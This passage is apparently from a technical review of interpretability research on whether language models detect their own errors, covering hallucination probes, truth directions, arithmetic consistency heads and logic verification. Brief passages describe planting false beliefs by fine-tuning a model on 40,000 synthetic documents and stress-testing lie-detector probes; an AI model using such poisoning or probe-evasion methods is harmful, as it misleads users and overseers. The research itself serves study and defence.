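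Cheang and colleagues suspected that the cause was how often each person appeared in the training text. As a stand-in for this, they used monthly Wikipedia page views to sort the subjects into three groups. For the least popular subjects, Llama's answers were 5% correct, 1% associated errors and 94% unassociated errors. For the most popular, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. The model therefore makes fewer errors about famous people, but a much larger share of those errors are associated.

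### Detection and refusal training

The researchers trained separate detectors for each kind of error, using 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, and tested them on 200 of each. The table gives AUC for Llama. The last row comes from a smaller test that compared five sampled answers to each question.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
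| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the subject's hidden states | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement between sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Page views contain no information about the answer, yet they predict unassociated errors almost as well as the best probe does. Much of the probes' success on these errors could therefore come from recognising obscure people, a frequency-driven signal. The best probe beats guessing on associated errors, but not by enough to be reliable. At a threshold of 0.5, the last-token probe classified about 90% of test items correctly when the errors were unassociated, and 64% when they were associated.

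Refusal training, which fine-tunes a model to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong, faces the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama on 1,000 errors, with a refusal as the desired response, and 1,000 correct answers to keep. After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused only 28% of the questions that had produced associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had previously answered correctly, so the training did not teach it to treat these two groups differently.

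Training directly on associated errors also worked poorly, and the model refused to answer in only 33% of new cases. The researchers think this is because unassociated errors have similar hidden states, so the model can learn one pattern that covers them, while the hidden state for each associated error mostly contains information about its own subject.

### How much of the similarity is built in

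Some of the resemblance between associated errors and correct answers follows from the definition. An error counts as associated only if blocking attention to the subject changes the output more than it does for the average correct answer, so both should depend on attention to the subject. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and point to two other interventions, which corrupted the hidden states of the subject tokens or of the last token. Both interventions changed the output strongly for correct answers and associated errors, and much less for unassociated errors.

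The subject-token result adds little, because corrupted subject tokens can affect the prediction only through attention, and the labelling had already selected errors that depend on attention to those tokens. The last-token result is more independent of the labelling, but it may partly reflect confidence. Removing the subject can change the output a lot when the model puts nearly all its probability on one name, but when the probability is spread over many common names, the output may already resemble what the model would predict without a subject. Selecting errors with large changes therefore tends to select confident ones, which may be why answer probability fails so completely on associated errors.

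The researchers also split only the wrong answers at the cutoff. They kept all correct answers in one group, even though some must fall below the cutoff, since it is the average for correct answers. A fairer test would split the correct answers at the same cutoff, then check whether a probe can tell right from wrong among answers that rely equally on the subject.

Two findings are harder to attribute to the definition. The first is that Wikipedia page views differ sharply between the two kinds of error, although they were not used in the labelling. The second is how the probes performed. An answer can depend heavily on the subject and still leave a separate trace of being wrong. If the model had checked these answers, a probe trained on 2,000 examples might have found that trace. The best probe reached 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72). For these four relations, the signal seems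 to come mainly from recall, with at most a weak contribution from verification.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, reached a similar conclusion without the attention-blocking test. They trained small models on invented biographies in which a surname determined an attribute, such as birth city, with probability ρ, and the attribute was otherwise random. As ρ rose, linear probes and confidence measures became much worse at detecting hallucinations. Refusal training also became less effective, and models with a billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million.

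The researchers then tested existing models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They measured the association between the entities in the question and those in the model's answer as

J = articles mentioning both / articles mentioning either

using Wikipedia articles. For two open models with 20 and 30 billion parameters, every detector did worse as J rose, and most were barely better than guessing in the group with the highest values. Larger models, including GPT-5, also became more confident and more consistent as J rose. This supports the link between strong associations and undetected errors, though J is only a rough guide to what a model has learned.

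Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about confidence-based detection, but it's less relevant to factual errors. The theorem counts a confident prediction about an unseen case as a detection failure, even in regions where 99% of such predictions would be correct.

A strong association can also produce a wrong answer even when the model has learned the right one. *HACK* (2025) singles out errors that a model makes with high certainty although separate tests show that it has learned the correct answer. In an associated hallucination, the model may or may not have learned the correct answer.

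### What a detector would leave behind

A detector that misses associated errors changes the mix of errors as well as their number. For example, given 1,000 of Llama's answers about the most popular subjects, a detector might flag 10% of correct answers, 15% of associated errors and 85% of unassociated errors. These rates are hypothetical, but Cheang and colleagues measured the mix of answers.

| | Answers | Flagged | Kept |
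|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 520 | 52 | 468 |
| Associated errors | 140 | 21 | 119 |
| Unassociated errors | 340 | 289 | 51 |
| Total | 1,000 | 362 | 638 |

The error rate falls from 48% to about 27% (170 of the 638 answers kept). Associated errors made up 29% of all errors at the start, but they make up 70% of those that remain (119 of 170). The detector would score well on the usual measures, since 86% of the answers it flags are wrong. Yet even if it caught every unassociated error, about 20% of the answers it kept would still be wrong.

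The result does not depend much on the exact rates. If a detector's scores for each group followed bell curves of equal width, AUCs of 0.69 and 0.93 would mean catching about 28% of associated errors and 79% of unassociated ones at the same false alarm rate. The error rate among the kept answers would again be about 27%, and 59% of the remaining errors would be associated ones. A single detector might do worse, because those AUCs come from separate detectors for each kind of error.

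For the least popular subjects, the originally assumed rates would reduce the error rate from 95% to 77%, and only 6% of the remaining errors would be of the associated kind. A single AUC for all questions does not show this difference. Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for the two kinds of error.

### When truth and text probability come apart

The evidence so far favours an explanation based on recall and frequency. The best counterevidence comes from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which tested sets of statements in which the true ones tend to be less probable as text than the false ones.

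Most of the statements were simple facts, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", and the models were three sizes of Llama 2. For affirmative statements about cities, truth and the log-probability of the text had a correlation of 0.85 in the largest model. For negated statements, the correlation was −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for Spanish words. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, though it makes the sentence false. A probe that measured only text probability would therefore rank many of these negated statements the wrong way round.

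The researchers built such probes for comparison. They had an earlier Llama model generate 10,000 passages, each ending in either the model's most probable token or its 100th most probable, and trained the probes to tell the two apart. The probes did well on affirmative statements about Spanish words, where the correlation between truth and log-probability was 0.95, but did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability were negatively correlated.

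Probes trained on true and false statements transferred better. Some learned only from statements comparing numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and the matching statements with "smaller". In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, these probes correctly classified more than 95% of the affirmative statements about Spanish words. A signal for probable text would not explain both this result and the comparison probe's failures.

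### Changing the model's verdict

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the direction that a probe finds. They gave it a statement about a Spanish word, followed by "This statement is:", and added the probe's direction to the hidden states of a false statement or subtracted it from those of a true one. They measured the effect of making a false statement look true as

effect = (D_changed − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

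where D is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model treats the altered false statement like a true one. Suppose D is normally −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the intervention raises it from −0.6 to 0.36. The effect is then 0.96/1.2, or 0.8.

The table gives the effects of difference-of-means directions learned from three kinds of text.

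| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" comparisons | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Probable and improbable text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The direction from city statements had the most consistent effect, even though the test statements were about Spanish words. This shows that the model's answer depends on information along that direction. But the direction for probable text also had a surprisingly large effect. In the 13-billion-parameter model, it worked better than the direction from number comparisons at making the model treat false statements as true.

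A likely reason, which the researchers suggest, is that truth and probability nearly coincide for affirmative statements about Spanish words, so the interventions can't separate the two explanations as well as the transfer tests do. Repeating the interventions on the negated statements, where the correlation is −0.89, would be a stronger test.

### Truth or a stored association

These results suggest that a truth probe doesn't only measure how probable a sentence is. The signal could still depend on stored associations, as in the toy network, where the "true" attribute was just the frequent one. A model could retrieve the association between Paris and France, then flip the signal when the sentence contains "not". That takes some computation, but the signal would be wrong whenever the stored association was false.

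Marks and Tegmark chose facts that their models had very likely learned, so stored associations nearly always matched the truth. Associated hallucinations are cases where they don't match, so the two studies are compatible. The number comparisons are harder to explain by stored associations, because a model is unlikely to have memorised an answer for each of the 1,980 pairs.

Marks and Tegmark also say that they can't distinguish truth from what people commonly believe. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a probe that separates claims people believed in a past era from claims considered false at the time was nearly at right angles to a truth probe. This is indirect evidence that the truth probe was not simply measuring whether someone might endorse a claim. But the comparison used past beliefs, not current ones, and the paper cautions that its truth probes may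 track coherence or likelihood.

### Later support and limits

Later work confirms that a signal can survive negation, but only in some layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements about cities. In layers 4 to 10, however, they ranked false negated statements above true ones almost every time, with an AUC near 0. Probes from the middle layers generalised well to negation. The early signal therefore looks like an association between a city and a country, which the model seems to combine with the word "not" only in later layers.

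*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports the same reversal in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction learned from affirmative statements reached an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. A direction that combined both kinds reached 0.954 on the negated statements.

The signal also depended on what the model knew. A direction fitted to 45 pairs of common facts had an AUC of 0.938, but the AUC on CounterFact was 0.792. Many of the facts in CounterFact are obscure, and the model could complete only 32% of a sample correctly. This is consistent with a signal based on stored knowledge, though the two sets of facts also differ in other ways.

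Probability can still mislead a probe trained on unsuitable data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) made false answers more likely than true ones by showing the model examples of wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded falsehoods. In two other tests, the truth conflicted with a character's beliefs or with a formatting instruction. Each of eight earlier probes failed at least one test. A new linear probe, trained on simple facts that included answers conflicting with instructions, passed all three. This suggests that a direction less dependent on likelihood exists, but that probes trained on standard data may not identify it.

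The clearest evidence that truth probes can track what a model has learned rather than what is true comes from training a model on false claims. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that all supported one false claim, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They repeated this with other claims. Standard truth probes then tended to classify the new claim as true and the original fact as false. The exceptions were mostly claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

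Slocum and colleagues then looked for a direction that could still reveal the false claims. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 20 true and 20 false claims, and fitted probes to separate true statements from false ones across many subjects. The probes detected most of the false claims on subjects they had not seen, although the researchers caution that the probes may have learned quirks of the synthetic documents. The probes failed on the most plausible claims, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

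## Computing and checking in arithmetic

A model can judge a factual statement correctly from recall alone, so it is hard to show that the model has checked anything. Arithmetic is easier to interpret because the right answer is certain, and researchers can find where it appears in the network and whether the model uses it to judge a written sum. Experiments on small models suggest that they compute the right sum but mostly don't use it for checking.

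### Mismatched numbers and wrong sums

Bertolazzi and colleagues asked four small models to judge solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 13 apples". They built the word problems from eight templates. Each problem added two single-digit numbers with a total of at least 10, and every wrong number was between 10 and 19. A wrong number's size alone therefore gave almost no clue to the error, unlike in the SONAR project, where the wrong sums were random numbers.

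The researchers paired each wrong solution with a correct version and gave credit only when the model judged both correctly. Random guessing would score 25%, and calling every solution correct would score zero.

| Model | "5 + 8 = 16", so Jane has 13 | "5 + 8 = 13", so Jane has 16 | "5 + 8 = 16", so Jane has 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 61% | 59% | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99% | 99% | 3% |
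| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 86% | 12% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 90% | 89% | 41% |

The model with extra mathematical training caught nearly every mismatch but almost none of the repeated mistakes. Yet all four models, including Qwen-2.5-1.5B, completed the equation correctly every time. "5 + 8 = 13" must be far more common in training text than "5 + 8 = 16", so even a signal based on frequency could have exposed the repeated mistake if it had influenced the verdict.

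### Activation patching

To find the parts of the network that produce the verdict, the researchers used activation patching, which copies some of a model's internal activity from one prompt into another. It takes three runs:

1. The model reads a solution with an error and predicts "invalid". The researchers save the output of each component.
2. The model reads the correct version and predicts "valid".
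3. The model reads the correct version again, but the researchers replace one component's output with the saved one.

If the prediction moves towards "invalid" in the third run, the component influences the verdict. Unlike a probe, which shows only that information is present, patching tests whether the model's output depends on it.

Qwen-2.5-1.5B has 84,715 connections between components at each token position, too many to patch one by one. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of each connection from a derivative:

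effect ≈ (z_error − z_correct) · ∂P/∂z

Here z is the activity passing through the connection in each of the two prompts, and P is the difference between the model's scores for "valid" and "invalid". The derivative measures how strongly P responds to a small change in z. The researchers ranked the connections by the size of the estimate and added them in that order until the selected connections reproduced the full model's average score difference. This took between 100 and 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total. Most were in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer.

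Such a set of connections is called a circuit. A circuit that reproduces a model's successes may not explain its failures. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested several circuits for a name-completion task in GPT-2 small. The circuits matched the model on 97% to 99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11% to 42% of its errors. Bertolazzi and colleagues built their circuits from prompts that the models had judged correctly. Those circuits alone can't explain why the models miss repeated mistakes, so the researchers had to intervene on the missed cases.

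### Consistency heads

Each attention sublayer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, each with its own weights over earlier tokens. Bertolazzi and colleagues found what they call consistency heads in the middle layers. The attention of these heads from the final answer to the sum is high when the digits match.

One of these attention heads is in layer 12 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers and encodes each digit as a separate token. All the totals began with 1, so the first digits always matched. The attention between the second digits was high when both numbers were 13, lower when one was 13 and the other 16, and high again when both were 16. The head responds in much the same way to a repeated mistake as to a correct solution, because it checks whether the two numbers match without verifying the sum.

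The researchers then replaced the attention patterns of two to six consistency heads in each model while it read a repeated mistake. The new patterns came from a prompt in which only the sum was wrong. Accuracy rose significantly in all four models, and the researchers used randomly chosen heads as a control. The experiment shows that these heads can control the verdict, but it is weaker evidence of how much they contribute at their normal strength, because the researchers also multiplied the copied patterns by 3.1 to 3.4.

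### The sum arrives too late

The circuits that compute 5 + 8 lie mainly in higher layers than the ones that produce the verdict. Bertolazzi and colleagues confirmed this order with linear probes trained to read the correct sum from prompts with a repeated mistake. The probes were nearly perfect in the upper layers, but in most of the models they did poorly in earlier layers. The hidden states do not yet fully encode the correct sum when the consistency heads compare the digits.

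Within a single pass through the network, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, even when attention carries it to a later token. A sum that first becomes available in layer 22 can therefore influence only the few layers above it. To bring it back to the lower layers, the model has to write it out as text.

Differences between the models give this explanation mixed support. Phi-3-Mini's middle layers already contained substantial information about the sum, and it caught more of the repeated mistakes than any other model. But the researchers also report moderate probe accuracy in the middle layers of Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, which caught the fewest. Having the sum early may therefore be necessary for checking but not sufficient.

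In a more direct test, the researchers moved the late information to an early layer of Qwen-2.5-1.5B. They took the hidden state from layer 22 at the first digit of the written sum and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. After the model reads "5 + 8 = 1", its upper layers prepare to predict a 3. Adding the hidden state presumably places information about this 3 next to the incorrect second digit, 6, early enough for the middle layers to compare them.

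Accuracy on repeated mistakes improved by "around 81%", which almost certainly means percentage points, from about 12% to 93%. The researchers say the change closes the gap, and a relative gain of 81% would reach only 22%. Accuracy on prompts where only the sum was wrong did not fall markedly. The other Qwen model and Phi-3-Mini also improved significantly, but Llama gained much less. The result suggests that the models can compare a written sum with the correct one when both are available early. It isn't conclusive, because the added hidden state contains everything in layer 22 at that position, not only the sum.

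### Reading two answers at the equals sign

Sun and colleagues studied mistakes that Gemma 2 2B makes itself, using probes on its hidden state at the equals sign. Besides their error detectors, they trained one probe to predict the first digit the model was about to write and another to predict the first digit of the true sum. In the last few of the model's 26 layers, both probes were right more than 90% of the time.

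The model got about half of the 800 sums wrong, so a probe that read only the model's upcoming answer would find the correct digit about half the time. Word frequency is also an unlikely explanation, because the sums came from about 320,000 possible ones, few of which can be common in training text.

Plots of the hidden states suggested a suitable form for the probe. In the deeper layers, the ten possible digits lay roughly in a circle, so the researchers built a circular probe that converts an angle into a digit:

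θ = atan2(w₁ · h, w₂ · h), digit = 10θ / 2π

The probe uses two lists of weights, w₁ and w₂, to turn the hidden state h into the vertical and horizontal coordinates of a point, and atan2 gives that point's angle. If the coordinates are 0.95 and −0.31, the angle is 108 degrees, or three tenths of a full turn, so the probe outputs 3. This probe did about as well as a small neural network on simple sums. A probe that placed the digits along a straight line failed, but logistic regression with separate weights for each digit worked well.

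The simplest error detector compares the two probes' readings. If one predicts that the model will write 7 and the other indicates that the correct digit is 8, the detector flags an error. Another version uses the angle between two circular probes trained together, and a third uses a small neural network trained to predict correctness directly. The best versions approached 95% accuracy.

The detectors' alarms would be less reliable in normal use, because Gemma 2 2B gets only about 1% of these sums wrong. If a detector were right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers, only about one alarm in six would point to a real error.

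### Partial sums and close calls

Sun and colleagues found evidence that their probes weren't doing the addition themselves. But they think the model's late layers more likely contain partial, noisy information about the sum, which the probe refines, than a clean copy of the right answer.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an explanation of what this partial information is. They had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and examined the final layer as it wrote each digit. To get a digit right, the model needs the total of that column and the carry from the columns to its right. They describe the carry with a quantity called the carry potential:

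Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the total of the next column to the right, r₂ the total of the one after that, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the carry. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ is 1.51 and the carry is 1.

In their account, the model estimates Φ with random noise and then rounds it down. They fitted noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. At that level, a potential of 1.51 almost never produces the wrong carry, but one of 1.98 does about 34% of the time, because a small upward error takes it past 2. The model's errors did cluster where Φ was near a whole number, and at the digit they studied most closely, 93% of errors were off by one. Two other models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, showed a similar pattern.

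A probe could read the digit Qwen3-4B was about to write with 99% accuracy and the true digit with 95%, but a probe for correctness reached only 82%. Wen and colleagues interpret the correctness probe as a measure of how close the hidden state is to the boundary between two digits. Under that interpretation, the probe detects neither a frequency-driven signal nor verification, because the model can still write the correct digit when the hidden state is near a boundary.

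Close calls can make a detector look better than it is when half the test answers are wrong. Suppose a model answers 10,000 sums, 500 of them close calls, and gets 100 of the close calls wrong and everything else right. A test set with the 100 wrong answers and 100 randomly chosen right ones would contain only about four right answers to close calls. A detector that flagged every close call would be 98% accurate on this set. In ordinary use, across all 10,000 sums, it would flag 500 answers, 400 of which would be right.

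A probe for the true digit could exploit the same imbalance. When nearly every sum that comes close to a different carry is an error, choosing the neighbouring digit for those sums will usually be right. The simpler probes could learn this rule only if most errors ran in the same direction, such as missed carries. Counting the errors of each kind would show whether this is so. Sun and colleagues balanced their data by digit and correctness, but not by how close each sum came to a different carry, so their results don't rule out this explanation.

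On data where most digits were right, Wen and colleagues found that a probe for the true digit recovered it for only 32% to 42% of the digits that three models got wrong. A probe can therefore sometimes read the right answer when the model makes a mistake, but perhaps less often than the balanced tests suggest. A fairer test of verification would compare right and wrong answers to sums with the same carry potential, where closeness can't separate them.

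### From bare sums to word problems

Sun and colleagues next tested whether the detectors worked when the addition was part of a longer solution. They took addition-only word problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions, and replaced the numbers with random three-digit ones. The model had to write each step as an equation in a fixed format, and they selected 685 steps, about half of them wrong.

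Detectors trained only on bare sums were about 85% accurate on these steps, close to detectors trained on the word problems themselves. When the model could write its reasoning freely, the accuracy of the best detector trained on sums of three- to five-digit numbers fell to 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. Results on bare sums were similar when the researchers mixed in subtraction, used numbers of up to five digits, or switched to Phi-3, a model of the same family that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested.

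This transfer suggests that the model represents a sum in much the same way whether it appears alone or in a word problem. It doesn't establish what the detector measures, since sums that leave the model uncertain of the answer would do so in both settings.

### A comparison from outside the model

One study finds that models fail to detect simple arithmetic errors, and the other that a detector can identify such errors from their hidden states with over 90% accuracy. Both can be true because an outside detector can make a comparison that the model doesn't make for itself. It can read the late layers, where both the answer the model is about to give and information about the correct one are available, and it doesn't have to finish the comparison within the model's remaining layers.

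The probes of Bertolazzi and colleagues show how this could also work for written mistakes. In the model's upper layers, they recovered the correct sum, 13, even though the text said 16 twice. The model usually calls such a solution valid, but a program would catch the error by comparing the sum the model computed, as read by the probe, with the written number.

Outside arithmetic, too, models can hold information without using it. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave models a value early in a long prompt, followed by a competing value, and asked for the first one at the end. When Qwen2.5-3B gave the wrong value, a linear probe on its final layer recovered the right one 74% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. The model only had to retrieve a value stated in the prompt, so the result shows unused information rather than a failed calculation.

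A model's stated confidence can also differ from a probe's estimate. In an example from *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B used 30 instead of 7 as the number of days in a week and rated its confidence in the solution 5 out of 5. A probe on its hidden states gave the solution an error score of 0.932. One example can't show whether the probe responded to the wrong number or to the problem being difficult for the model.

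### Larger models and other operations

Both main studies used models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and tested mostly addition. It is still unknown whether consistency heads have the same role in much larger models. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) includes a 24-billion-parameter model in a related experiment on subtraction, but that experiment tracks when models settle on the sign of an answer and does not test whether they can check a written result. The models got the sign right in 237 of 240 cases.

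Large models make some of the same mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Many errors were wrong carries in columns next to a total of 9 or 10, which correspond to a carry potential close to 1. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were of this kind. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often misaligned the digits. A detector that had learned to recognise close calls might miss these misalignments, because a model can carry correctly and still add the wrong digits.

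Multiplication may need a different detector too. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found that the carry account did not fit Qwen3.5-2B's multiplication errors. In the tens column, 93% of the model's wrong digits had the same parity as the correct digit (both odd or both even), compared with about 44% expected by chance. Similar-sized Llama and Gemma models did not show this pattern. The study examined only written answers, so it is unclear whether the hidden states would reveal these errors.

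Reasoning models could behave differently because they write out intermediate steps before giving a verdict. If such a model recalculates 5 + 8 and writes 13, its lower layers can compare the written 13 with the 16 in the original solution. Consistency heads might then help catch the mistake they miss when the model answers at once. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) mentions earlier work that linked particular attention heads in reasoning models to verification and backtracking, but that link alone does not show whether the heads compare an answer with a fresh calculation. Running the prompts with repeated mistakes, with and without room for the model to redo the sum, would test this directly.

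## Separating verification from plausibility in logic and code

Researchers can label answers to logic problems and computer programs as correct or incorrect without consulting facts about the world, as they can with sums. They only need to check whether a conclusion follows from its premises or a program passes its tests. Changing one word or symbol can also turn a correct answer into a foil that looks almost identical. Researchers have used such foils to test whether a probe's signal comes from verification or from plausibility, and whether hidden states add anything to what the model's output already reveals. These are separate questions, because a model could verify an answer and also show the result in its output probabilities.

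### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues studied both issues with Qwen3-0.6B, a small model. They wrote 30 proof patterns, each 8 to 16 steps long, in 20 subject areas, which gave 600 arguments. They presented each argument once with its true conclusion and once with a foil, and asked the model whether the conclusion followed from the premises. One true conclusion was "the application builds successfully and CI marks the module as tested", where CI is software that tests code automatically. Its foil swapped "application" and "module". The model answered YES to all 1,200 questions, and it still never answered NO when the order of the answer options was changed.

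Their linear probe nevertheless reached an AUC of 0.964. The researchers trained it on 29 patterns and tested it on the 30th, repeating this so that each pattern was held out once, so the probe could not succeed by memorising patterns. They also chose the layer using only the training patterns. The AUC was at least 0.90 for every pattern, and the probe classified 89.8% of the conclusions correctly.

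Measures based only on the text did much worse. Counting the words that a conclusion shares with its premises gave an AUC of 0.759, and a general-purpose encoder gave 0.642. The probe's own AUC was at most 0.60 up to layer 4 and reached about 0.95 by layer 16. Villuri and colleagues take this rise as a sign that the model computes a judgement instead of picking up surface features. But judging whether a sentence is plausible takes computation too, so the rise doesn't show where the signal comes from.

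### What the probe can do without the premises

To find out how much of the signal came from checking the conclusion against the premises, the researchers removed the premises from the input and trained a probe on the conclusions alone. The AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.817. When they instead replaced the premises with those of another argument, the AUC was 0.828. About two-thirds of the probe's advantage over chance (an AUC of 0.5) therefore remained without the premises needed to check the conclusion.

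These averages hide the contrast between negations and role swaps described earlier. Without the premises, the probe still did well on negated conclusions (0.933) but only slightly better than guessing on role swaps (0.592). Inserting "not" often makes a sensible statement odd, while swapping the roles leaves fewer such clues.

The table gives the probe's AUC, with the premises, for a larger set that includes 503 foils made by fixed rules.

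| How the foil differs from the true conclusion | Foils | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Main clause negated by a rule | 329 | 0.994 |
| Negation added or removed by a language model | 527 | 0.985 |
| "Some" strengthened to "all" | 106 | 0.975 |
| Roles swapped | 46 | 0.917 |
| Parts of two joined statements exchanged | 27 | 0.864 |
| One name or thing replaced by another | 68 | 0.76 to 0.81 |

The overall AUC on this set was 0.968, but that figure mostly reflects negations, which make up 856 of the 1,103 foils. Weighting the seven groups of foils equally (the last row combines two) gives an average of 0.900. The probe did worst on the replaced names, where a reader would have to check the premises to see which name belongs in the conclusion.

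The strong result on role swaps depends on the premises, but it doesn't prove that the model carried out the deduction. If the premises mention that the application builds, a foil in which the module builds matches them less closely than the true conclusion does, even though both contain the same words. A model could detect this mismatch without following the argument. To rule this out, researchers could choose foils that share as many phrases with the premises as the true conclusions do.

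### Valid arguments with false conclusions

Plausibility and validity can also conflict. The syllogism "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid, although its conclusion is false. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, used 1,280 syllogisms covering all four combinations of valid or invalid arguments with true or false conclusions. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B judged validity correctly when it had to answer immediately.

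| | Conclusion true in the real world | Conclusion false in the real world |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid argument | 68% | 98% |

The researchers measure the influence of plausibility by averaging the two losses in accuracy:

content effect = ½ [(100 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)] = 34.8 percentage points

A model that judged only by plausibility would score 100 on this measure, and one that ignored plausibility would score zero. When the models could write out their reasoning first, the effect fell to 9.6 points for Qwen2.5-32B and from 21.3 to 1.4 for Qwen3-14B.

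The hidden states also mix validity with plausibility. The difference-of-means directions for "valid" and "true" had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64, compared with at most 0.13 between "valid" and two unrelated properties. Adding the "true" direction to the hidden states could reverse the model's judgment of whether an argument was valid. A probe that uses the "valid" direction would therefore tend to score plausible conclusions higher, whether or not they follow from the premises.

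Some of this overlap may come from the method, because the researchers sorted the arguments by the model's own verdicts, which already favoured plausible conclusions. Sorting by actual validity, with equal numbers of true and false conclusions in each group, would show how much overlap remains. Written reasoning also reduced the content effect without making the two directions significantly less similar, so the overlap alone doesn't determine how biased the verdicts are.

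### A task where the answer alone gives no clue

The maze task by Villuri and colleagues removes plausibility altogether, because every false position for the ant is the true endpoint of another path. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time.

| Path length | Probe without the path | Output margin | Probe with the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 moves | 0.500 | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| 4–6 moves | 0.500 | 0.538 | 0.581 |

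The signal on short paths must come from comparing the position with the moves. The method nearly fails on long paths, despite 1,600 examples. This is reassuring in one respect, because a strong signal where the model can't do the task would probably come from a flaw in the test.

However, a model could compare a position with the moves by matching digits, as the consistency heads do in arithmetic, without adding up the moves. For example, three units left and two units up lead to (−3, 2), which repeats the numbers in the path, while a false position taken from another path will often contain different numbers. Matching would also become less useful on longer paths, where several moves along the same axis add up to a new number, so it would produce the same decline. Testing paths whose endpoints share no numbers with their moves would distinguish matching from calculation.

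### The verdict in the output margin

The same experiments show that much of what a probe finds in the hidden states is also available in the model's output. The output margin, the score for YES minus the score for NO, can be written as

m = u · h

where h is the final hidden state and u is the list of output weights for YES minus the list for NO. The margin is therefore a linear score like a probe's, except that its weights come from the model's own training. If the model has to choose between the two words, it answers YES when m is above zero.

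In the logic task, this margin had an AUC of 0.887 but was above zero for all 1,200 questions. Suppose two true conclusions have margins of 3.6 and 3.1, and two foils have margins of 2.7 and 2.2. Both true conclusions rank above both foils, but a threshold of zero labels all four YES. A threshold of 2.93, about the value the researchers fitted, would classify all four correctly.

On the real data, this single change raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. The researchers again fitted the threshold on 29 proof patterns and tested it on the 30th. They got the same accuracy without labels by setting the threshold at the median margin, which worked only because they knew half the conclusions were true.

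The overlap between the margins of true conclusions and foils limits how much the threshold can help. The two groups' average margins were 1.72 standard deviations apart. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold is halfway between the averages, 0.86 standard deviations from each. About 80.5% of each group then falls on the correct side, which is almost exactly the accuracy the researchers observed.

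Giving the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect as changing the threshold. The average margin moved from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to about 82%, while the ranking of the conclusions stayed similar. When the model could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, accuracy reached 90.2%. No threshold on the original margin could achieve this, so the written steps probably added new computation.

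### Larger models leave less to uncover

The probe's advantage over the output margin shrank in larger models. The advantage in the table comes from unrounded AUCs.

| Logic task | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
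| AUC of output margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage in AUC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model's written answers were less accurate than the 4B model's because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. For the two larger models, the 95% confidence intervals for the probe's advantage only just exclude zero.

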